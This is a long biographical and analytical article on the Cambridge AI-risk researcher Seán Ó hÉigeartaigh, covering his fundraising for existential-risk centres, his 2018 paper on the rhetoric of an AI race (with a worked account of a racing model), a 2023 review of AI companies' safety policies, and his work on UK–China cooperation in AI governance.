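# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and research on AI risk at Cambridge

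## Raising money and hiring for a new field, 2011 to 2016

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. He trained as a geneticist and now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of two Cambridge centres that he helped to set up. He has advised the United Nations, the OECD and the British government up to ministerial level, according to the university's Centre for Science and Policy (*Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*). He is important to the subject partly because he raised money and hired staff early on, which gave academics paid posts to study AI risk when few universities offered any. He is also important for his later argument that talk of an AI "race" between the United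 States and China is misleading and dangerous.

The field Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in 2011 took its name from existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2002. It covers a war that killed everyone or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, but not the Black Death, since the survivors rebuilt. Judging damage to humanity's "prospects" requires some view of what its future ought to hold, a point critics later stressed.

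Very few people were then paid to study such risks as a single subject. Many specialists worked on nuclear weapons, epidemics or the climate, but in separate disciplines. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, then had five full-time staff. A small charity in California, the Singularity Institute, worked on AI, but Cambridge did not yet have an organisation of this kind.

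### Oxford

In September 2011, some months before Trinity College Dublin awarded him his doctorate in genome evolution, Ó hÉigeartaigh became project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a sister project of FHI that shared its director and premises. From September 2013 to April 2015 he was FHI's senior academic manager. He describes this post in his *Curriculum Vitae* as "deputy directorial", and writes that between 2011 and 2015 he increased the full-time staff from 5 to 16 and more than doubled the budget.

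Those are his own figures, but they fit an interview from partway through the period. In April 2014, FHI had twelve staff and an annual budget of about £700,000, according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Nick Beckstead was a research fellow there and warned readers of his possible bias. More than 80 per cent of the money came from academic and industry funders through two large projects, which would end in August 2015 and April 2016. FHI had reserves of about £100,000. A year of one researcher's time cost around £55,000 at minimum, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of administration. FHI had recently advertised a single post and found four applicants it wanted, but it had money for only one.

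Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that one of his main goals was to take over management and meetings with funders from Bostrom, so that Bostrom could spend the time on research and strategy.

He also did some research. In December 2012 he organised the Winter Intelligence Conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The conference led to a forecasting paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. It classified predictions by the kind of claim and the kind of support behind it. Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2* applies this scheme to Hubert Dreyfus, an early philosophical critic of AI. Dreyfus gave no dates, but made claims about obstacles in the field and about other people's forecasts. He supported them with philosophical argument and the "outside view",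 which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. The 2014 paper analysed four more predictions in the same way: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain drives.

In the abstract, which Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong, the authors concluded that expert judgement about when AI would arrive was poor, that experts were generally overconfident, that explicit models did better than expert judgement, and that all types of prediction needed wider margins of uncertainty. Five famous cases, picked by hand, can show how a forecast goes wrong but are weak evidence of how often it happens. *How We're Predicting AI*, a companion paper by Armstrong and Sotala (2012) that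 Ó hÉigeartaigh did not co-write, gives better evidence of this because it used a database of 95 dated predictions. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The result counts equally against confident claims that AGI is near and confident claims that it is far off, which left people raising money to prepare for it to argue from uncertainty about its timing.

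### From an announcement to a staffed centre

The press was writing about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) well before it began work at Cambridge. Its founders were Huw Price, the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They publicised the plan in November 2012. Of sixteen news stories that betterthanwell (2012) collected in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, all but *New Scientist*'s referred to the Terminator or HAL. In a comment on that page, Ó hÉigeartaigh, then still at FHI, explained that CSER had published nothing because it had no employees and was still looking for seed money.

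Price approached FHI about joint bids, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed two rounds but failed in the last. A smaller application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed, though reviewers had ranked both highly. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the European rejection to the size of the request and to the subject, which was not a traditional academic discipline. When a reader asked why the founders did not pay for the centre themselves, he answered that Price and Rees lacked that kind of wealth, and that a body with outside money, particularly from respected academic funders, "probably looks more reputable". He also thought it would waste the founders' time to answer general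 email and fill in grant forms when they could be making connections that he could not.

By April 2014 CSER had received £60,000 from Tallinn, less than the full cost of one researcher at Oxford for a year, and another £24,000 that let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. He gave Beckstead a plan for each level of funding. With £1.5m to £2m, CSER would hire a director, four postdoctoral researchers and a half-time administrator for three years; with about £5m, it could carry out the programme in the large grant application. He became executive director in October 2014 and kept his Oxford post until the following April. Over the next year, funding came close to the level in the middle plan and then exceeded it. His CV lists four grants.

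| Grant | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks | £1.8m | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8m | Several, unnamed |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3m | Unnamed |
| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy, joint with Oxford | £1m | Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |

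The largest grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists it as $2,744,668 for a general method of assessing and managing dangers from new technology. The AI policy money came from a grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity, with Musk's backing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 to the programme as a whole. The joint centre won the biggest award from a field of nearly 300 applicants, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

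Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the £0.8m of the two remaining grants only to "combined funding sources" and names no funder for the £0.3m. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CCCR 2016* (2016) thanks the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Future of Life Institute for additional support. Either may have contributed to these grants, but the acknowledgement relates to a conference.

The four grants add up to £3.9m. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives a larger total of over £6m since January 2013 for all the successful bids he led, from academic, philanthropic and industry sources, but does not itemise it. He was a co-investigator on each of the four grants. Price directed the Templeton project and Bostrom was lead investigator for the AI policy centre, so "raising" the money meant building bids with senior professors who were named as the leads.

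### The first researchers

Most of the money paid for postdoctoral researchers. In March 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised up to four posts in *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015). Three projects were ready to start: the ethics of extreme technological risk with the economist Partha Dasgupta, horizon-scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new dangers) with the conservation biologist William Sutherland, and responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy. Applicants could also propose a different project in 1,500 words.

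In Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, a reader with doubts about applying asked what an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer had in common, and who would supervise someone from a field that the centre lacked. Price replied that most recruits would publish in the journals of their home disciplines, which would spread the concern there. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER would arrange supervision case by case, and offered to read half-page sketches before people wrote full applications. He admitted that some disciplines had had little exposure to the subject because of what he called "founder effect", a term geneticists use for the loss of variety when a few individuals start a new population.

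The first round produced three appointments: Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google; Yang Liu, a decision theorist from Columbia University; and Bonnie Wintle, who came from a centre for biosecurity risk analysis. In October the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised four more posts, all on the Templeton project. One was for an academic project manager, a role Ó hÉigeartaigh regarded as CSER's worst bottleneck.

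CSER grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight by August 2016, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). Avin was building a classification of global catastrophes, Liu worked on decision theory for advanced AI, and Wintle worked on horizon-scanning. Catherine Rhodes worked on biotechnology governance, Simon Beard on population ethics, Julius Weitzdorfer on disaster law, and Adrian Currie on how scientific culture handles extreme risk. Only Liu's post was mainly about AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the early grants leaned towards philosophy and social science, and he hoped to hire more scientists later. Most of the grants also barred spending on managers and communications staff, and without new money CSER's funding would end in September 2018.

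The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) offered a way round that short horizon, at least for AI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER with Price and others, and in December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded it £10m over ten years. At Oxford's 2014 price of £77,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for about 130 researcher-years. Price and the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani led the centre from Cambridge, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CFI's remit was broader than CSER's and included nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. He most valued the length of the grant, because it let talented people expect a lasting career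 in the area. CFI opened in October 2016 with Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat who later became Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author, as executive director.

Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the 2016 update as CSER's executive director, but his later titles are harder to trace. The Centre for Science and Policy says he led CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020 and was acting director from 2021 to 2023, while the OECD's profile, *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists him as interim executive director. "Acting" and "interim" almost certainly refer to the same period, which ended when the historian Matthew Connelly took over in July 2023. CSER's own pages give no date for the end of his original executive directorship, which came sometime between 2016 and 2021.

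### Donors and ideas

Ó hÉigeartaigh was acting director when Luke Kemp, a CSER colleague, and Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI published a long critique of the field that both institutes had built. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existential risk research rested on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism holds that there is value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest sum of well-being, counting people who might one day exist. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future. Together, these beliefs can lead to odd conclusions. On Bostrom's fuller account, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp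 doubted that many people would agree. They also thought the assumptions influenced policy, since leading texts recommended research on safe AGI where they might have considered delaying or stopping AGI.

They complained that the field got its money from a few very rich people, some of whom also held advisory positions. Tallinn had co-founded CSER and Musk sat on its advisory board. Open Philanthropy had given FHI over $14m and, by December 2021, $196m for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. Cremer added in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was warranted. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the money.) Several funders replied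 under her post that they would hold nothing against the pair, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to fund more criticism. These assurances were useful, but they are little evidence of what junior researchers had expected beforehand. Another reader thought that the paper was too broad and too quick to make assertions, and that it ignored the standard replies to its objections.

Ó hÉigeartaigh does not appear to have published a reply. His fundraising record partly supports the charge about donors. Tallinn's gift got CSER started, and about a quarter of the £3.9m came from Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute. But nearly half came from Templeton, and CFI's much larger grant came from Leverhulme. Neither foundation had a stake in the technology industry's quarrels over AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also tried public funders first, and they had turned him down.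 On the charge that the field's ideas are narrow, Cremer and Kemp themselves cite a classification of catastrophes by Avin and colleagues among the few alternatives to Bostrom's framework. Avin began that project as one of CSER's first recruits. Cremer and Kemp add that researchers cite these alternatives far less often.

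## The 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for AI that aimed, among other things, "to build China's first-mover advantage". That September Vladimir Putin spoke by live video to 16,000 selected Russian schools. He said AI was the future "for all humankind" and whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world", as WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reported. Companies were also competing for the few people who could do AI research.

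In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) asked what harm the rhetoric of an AI race might do. The paper is five pages long and dated 15 November 2017, when Cave ran CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER. It shared the best paper award at the 2018 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society with a paper on making deep reinforcement learning easier to explain. The award was sponsored by the Partnership on AI, which CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018) describes as an organisation of the world's leading AI firms.

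### Talking about a race, running one and winning one

A race narrative describes AI development as a contest that one country or company will win, whether or not such a contest exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict.

The narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to treat regulation as a handicap, and *Against the new space race* lists pressure to regulate less among the effects of comparing AI to the race to the Moon. Assuming a race also leaves people little room to ask whether winning it would be good for everyone, as Chatham House (2023) observed. The narrative may also start a race, since each side only has to believe that the other is trying to win.

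An actual race adds direct pressure on developers. A rival may get ahead while a developer spends time on testing, and a developer that fears a rival has reason to keep its work secret, which makes joint safety research harder.

A separate danger is that, even if the technology works perfectly, whoever wins might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could dominate all rivals. In October 2017 both authors attended a workshop in Tokyo on avoiding an AI race. In their account of the workshop, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership cite the British Empire as a precedent. By 1900 a country of 40 million people had used its technological lead to take control of about a quarter of the world's land and population.

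These dangers need different remedies. More careful language might prevent a race from starting, but it would do much less about one already under way. Better safety engineering would reduce accidents but leave the winner just as powerful.

### Why racing can cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put the claim that competition makes developers less careful into mathematical form. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and acknowledges helpful discussions with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

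Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

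Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the gap between them is 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − 0.2. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − 0.2 to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team will therefore stay behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − 0.2, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.2/*e*. The leader keeps its lead only if its safety is at or below that level, which is capped at 1.

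At *e* = 1 the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 its safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. At *e* = 0.2 it can take every precaution and the risk disappears. The leader has the same skill and the same lead in all three cases, and the only difference is how much its rival minds losing.

Since capabilities vary, the paper also works out the average risk over all possible gaps. With µ set to 1, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

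| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Throughout the table, risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's position, including their own. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions.

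Rhetoric could plausibly affect two variables in this model, though it is not one itself. Describing a rival as one that must never be allowed to win would raise *e*. Describing the rival as close behind would shrink the lead that the front-runner thinks it has. If a front-runner at *e* = 1 had a lead of 0.2 but believed it was 0.1, it would choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90 per cent risk when it could have won with an 80 per cent risk.

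The model is too simple for its percentages to be read as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a fuller version could give teams different levels of enmity, make their information imprecise, and let them react to one another over time. The model also has no government. In comments on LessWrong's *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that developers might need some safety just to make a product that works. The second point is more fundamental, because the model treats every precaution as a disadvantage in the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) used a model with setbacks and reprimands for unsafe behaviour, and found that the outcome also depends heavily on how soon anyone could win.

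### What researchers could do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider how the research community might respond, and briefly explore ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also working on practical proposals, and in May 2017 he joined a small workshop in Prague at the offices of GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017), the workshop report he co-wrote, suggested that competitors begin with cooperation that would cost them little commercially, such as shared work on safety. Developers could get safety advice anonymously from a kind of "AI safety helpline" without disclosing what they were building, and alliances could admit new members gradually. The report also recommended joint work on problems in existing systems, such as bias and the difficulty of interpreting what they do. Firms would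 have reason to solve these whether they expected AGI within ten years or in a hundred.

According to the same write-up, which cited the Armstrong model, some forms of cooperation might seem intuitive and yet make AI less safe. Openness is the obvious example, because firms that tell one another how far they have got move towards the riskier columns of the table. However, secrecy makes trust harder to build, and trust is one of the few things that might lower enmity. The helpline is a sensible compromise, since it would spread safety methods without revealing anyone's progress.

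Ó hÉigeartaigh sketched a different way of describing AGI development in *AGI*, the slides for a 2019 talk on racing and cooperating. In his "ideal world", AGI would be a global cooperative venture, under safe control, and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in the benefits. The slides leave for discussion what a joint development project or a worldwide agreement on benefits might look like, and what would be "good enough" if the ideal proved out of reach.

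### Three objections

One objection to the case against racing is that competition is useful. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts this up to a point, and one of his slides says that competition "can drive innovation". According to Rosa and colleagues, some of the discussion at the Tokyo workshop went further, suggesting that a race might be a helpful stimulus and might be better managed than avoided. GoodAI, which was then planning a prize competition called "AI Race Avoidance", decided to look for another name. In the Armstrong model, competition does little damage if skill counts for much more than risk-taking (a high µ), because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. Two bitterly opposed teams that know nothing about capabilities will take full precautions once µ reaches 2. The case against racing therefore depends on how much of a lead a developer can gain by skimping on safety, which the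 model has to assume.

A second objection is that people talk about a race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly concede this in their abstract, where they say the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy". *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, goes further and describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. An article in Lawfare disputes this for the economy, arguing that AI products have few of the network effects that let an early leader keep a market.

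Even a real rivalry would not show that racing is wise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Racing might make sense against an opponent that was certain to race, but the paper finds such certainty implausible and says that deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent. This is a good reply to people who treat the other side's behaviour as fixed, but it is weaker if the slow period before AGI is itself dangerous, a possibility that Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open. Ó hÉigeartaigh later took up the separate question of whether China is racing towards AGI.

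The third and most awkward objection is that a paper about the dangers of an AI race puts the words "AI race" in front of more readers. Participants at the Tokyo workshop discussed whether to look for solutions in public at all. Rosa and colleagues recorded the answer that if a race is taking place, nobody gains by keeping quiet about it, and that open discussion builds trust. They also wanted to avoid "fearmongering", and thought a positive message might motivate people better in the long run.

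That answer works well for a race that has already begun but less well for one that has not, and the 2018 paper's distinctive claim is that the narrative is itself risky. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work shows how easy it is to repeat that narrative. *Avoiding the Precipice*, published less than two weeks before the date on the paper and meant to help prevent a race, states without qualification that "first-mover advantage will be decisive in determining the winner". Critics of the narrative can also unintentionally retain parts of it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, accepts that competition between Washington and Beijing is real, but complains that even nuanced accounts still treat AI as a game for two players and overlook what most of the world is building.

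### Several races at once

By his 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh was distinguishing more carefully between different AI races. His slides on "'races' in contemporary AI" list national strategies, competition for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. These contests have different and changing leaders, and none has an obvious end point. A company might have the best researchers but lose customers to a rival, and a country might publish the most ambitious strategy without having the best researchers or the most customers.

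Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed a race to AGI separately, as a "speculative future prospect" that could at some point come to seem imminent. He turned claims that *Avoiding the Precipice* had made into questions, "No room for many winners?" and "Unassailable leadership achievable?" Below them he wrote "Beliefs matter". If enough powerful people thought that the first AGI would bring unassailable leadership, they might race for it even if they were wrong, so the way people described AGI beforehand could affect whether the race happened. On his last slide he still asked, "How do we talk about an AGI race?"

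The Tokyo participants had similarly distinguished existing competition over narrow AI from a future winner-takes-all contest, which they thought might be widely recognised in "possibly 15 years", or about 2032. That estimate now looks late, since by 2025 *Against racing to AGI* was responding to various actors who openly advocated a race.

Later writers took up the 2018 paper's warning more readily than its distinctions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the point that both the narrative of a race and an actual race carry risks. It then says that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", and that in practice a race "has long since established itself". The claim about precautions and cooperation is close to the original argument, but the claim that a race is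 already established rules out the possibility that made the argument about language urgent, that there might still be time to stop a race from starting.

The concern about safety has lasted better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The leader in the Armstrong model is in the same position when *e* is high. The article adds that regulation can sometimes restrain such a race within a country but is much harder to impose between countries, because the competitors would have to agree on limits themselves.

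## Working with Chinese researchers on AI governance, 2019 to 2025

Countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI unless some people on each side are already talking to each other. From 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to build such contacts between British and Chinese researchers. He did much of this through AI:FAR, which combined work on AI at CSER and CFI and was running by 2020.

### The Cambridge programme

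AI:FAR's researchers study how AI might have lasting or extreme effects on society, look for actions that would help across a range of possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put recommendations into effect.

The early staff included Haydn Belfield, Matthijs Maas, Martina Kunz, Alexa Hagerty and Jess Whittlestone, who was a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes work on the ethics of using AI in the Covid-19 pandemic, benchmarks for measuring AI progress, and ways for developers to prove claims about the safety of their systems. Whittlestone also wrote a paper on early warning signs of major advances with Carla Zoe Cremer, who later co-wrote the critique of existential risk research. The programme now focuses on powerful general-purpose AI and the companies that build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-directors are Henry Shevlin and John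 Burden, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility*.

Tallinn, whose gift had got CSER started, also supported AI:FAR. In 2024 a panel that advises him on grants recommended $280,000 for the programme, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Recommendations from the three advisers on the "Fairness Track" accounted for $233,000 of this, and a formula that averaged all the advisers' preferences accounted for the rest. The six advisers on the main track recommended nothing for the programme. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list a grant to AI:FAR. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the main-track advisers that year.

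### Present policies and future risks

The programme's range reflects a view Ó hÉigeartaigh had already set out with Cave. Research on the effects of AI had split into two camps, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on less certain dangers such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the camps were wrong to ignore each other. They wrote that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later, and that people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

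This is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's work, but it does not help a funder decide how to divide money between them. It also keeps the two labels. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* objects to these labels, arguing that people use them inconsistently and that they poorly describe how researchers' priorities really differ.

A review of company safety policies in autumn 2023 put the bridging idea into practice, since it judged current documents partly by how well they prepared for more dangerous systems. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas, including security, testing and the reporting of information to governments. On 27 October it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice in the same areas. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose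 models.)

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the guide. A team of 15 gave each policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
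|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security and preventing misuse |

"Responsible capability scaling" means deciding in advance which new abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if they appeared. Only Anthropic had published such a policy. None of the six companies met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess their training data or preparing to withdraw a model rapidly in a worst case. All six met the practice of doing safety research, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

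The percentages look more exact than they are. Anthropic's 82 per cent is about 69 points, which a company could earn by clearly meeting 27 practices and possibly meeting the other 15. Every practice counts equally, so a strong research programme can make up for weak security. The reviewers also marked what companies had written, and a company might not follow its own policy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was more critical. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), it found most of the government's requests reasonable but complained that they left out independent risk assessment. It judged none of the companies' policies "close to adequate", though some much better than others. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can score well against a list of requests that leaves out something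 important.

The reviewers most urgently asked the other five companies to publish scaling policies. OpenAI did so in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft by February 2025. The reviewers also wanted regulation, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The 2023 scores could not measure whether companies kept their promises, and outsiders still find this hard to check.

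### The case for cooperation

The work with China began with a workshop in Cambridge's network in July 2019. Scholars came from British, Chinese and Japanese universities, and several reported that Western meetings about Chinese AI had excluded Chinese participants. The paper *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* followed in 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone wrote it with Yang Liu, one of CSER's first three recruits; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Zhe Liu, a philosopher at Peking University.

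They argued that misunderstanding does more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreement, "than is often supposed", but did not claim that it matters more than disagreement. They expected deep differences to remain over the relationship between the individual and the state, and over how closely civilian and military work should mix, but thought people could not tell how large these differences were until they had cleared up the misunderstandings.

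One of their examples is China's 2017 AI plan. Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so an English translator has to choose between them. Participants in the 2019 workshop, and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, took the plan's goal for 2030 to be "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Some English versions translated it as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience in 2017 that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that their government had said so.

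The change of article did make the plan sound more aggressive, but it explains only part of what Schmidt said. He went beyond even the stronger translation, because a country could be the world's main centre of AI innovation without dominating the industries that use it. Fu, as a diplomat, also had reasons to prefer the gentler reading. The authors accept that the difference in wording is, in one sense, not substantial.

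They give two further examples. Western commentators often described China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens, but it was many separate schemes, a lot of them aimed at fraud and local corruption. Many also assumed that China cared little about data privacy, yet in November 2019 its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet privacy standards. The app bans are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show a government protecting people's data from companies, whereas Western critics usually worry about what the government does with the data. The paper mentions the use of AI to track the Uighur minority as a source of mistrust, and better translation would not remove that concern.

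Chinese scholars at the workshop said that their own colleagues also made errors, tending to treat the United States as the whole West and so missing how much stricter European privacy law was. But the language barrier is greater for Western researchers, since very few of them read Chinese, while many Chinese researchers read English.

### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on values

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people whose values differ, even when they understand each other perfectly, can still agree on what to do. They borrow two ideas from law and political philosophy. In Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", people settle a particular case while disagreeing about the principles behind it. In John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", people support the same rule for different reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor had applied Rawls's idea to human rights, which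 a Buddhist and a Western liberal might both defend from very different views of the person.

For AI, this means governments need not agree about everything. The authors think different countries could reasonably have different rules for AI in healthcare, where cultures weigh the trade-offs differently. They see a much stronger need for common rules on systems that one region builds and another uses, and on military AI, where automated systems might escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene.

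Critics of this approach worry that rules everyone can accept will be too thin to require anything. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong made this objection to similar proposals in information ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a rule supported by several traditions should be harder to challenge than one that rests on a single tradition. That is plausible if each side endorses the rule itself, but less so if the sides have agreed only on a word such as "fairness" and would apply it differently, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

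One of their examples also points to a gap in the argument. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that countries reached without a shared moral philosophy, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Those governments stayed out because they wanted to keep their weapons, not for lack of a better theory of consensus.

### Recommendations and results

The paper gives academics a particular role because they can talk openly when officials cannot, and can work with a foreign colleague while strongly criticising that colleague's government. Its main recommendations are joint research projects, translation of important documents, major conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

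In November 2019 Price and Zeng launched the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing, with a memorandum of understanding between the Cambridge side and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (ChinUK, 2019). ChinUK lists Price as co-director until 2021 and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng as the current co-directors. The centre's stated purpose was to link Eastern and Western traditions in research on AI risks, safety, ethics and governance (ChinUK, *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance*, 2019).

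There were also annual workshops. Organisers from Cambridge, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University ran the December 2021 workshop, which mainly addressed distrust and poor coordination between regions, according to the International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng co-chaired the third workshop in December 2022. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes the workshop as building on their paper.

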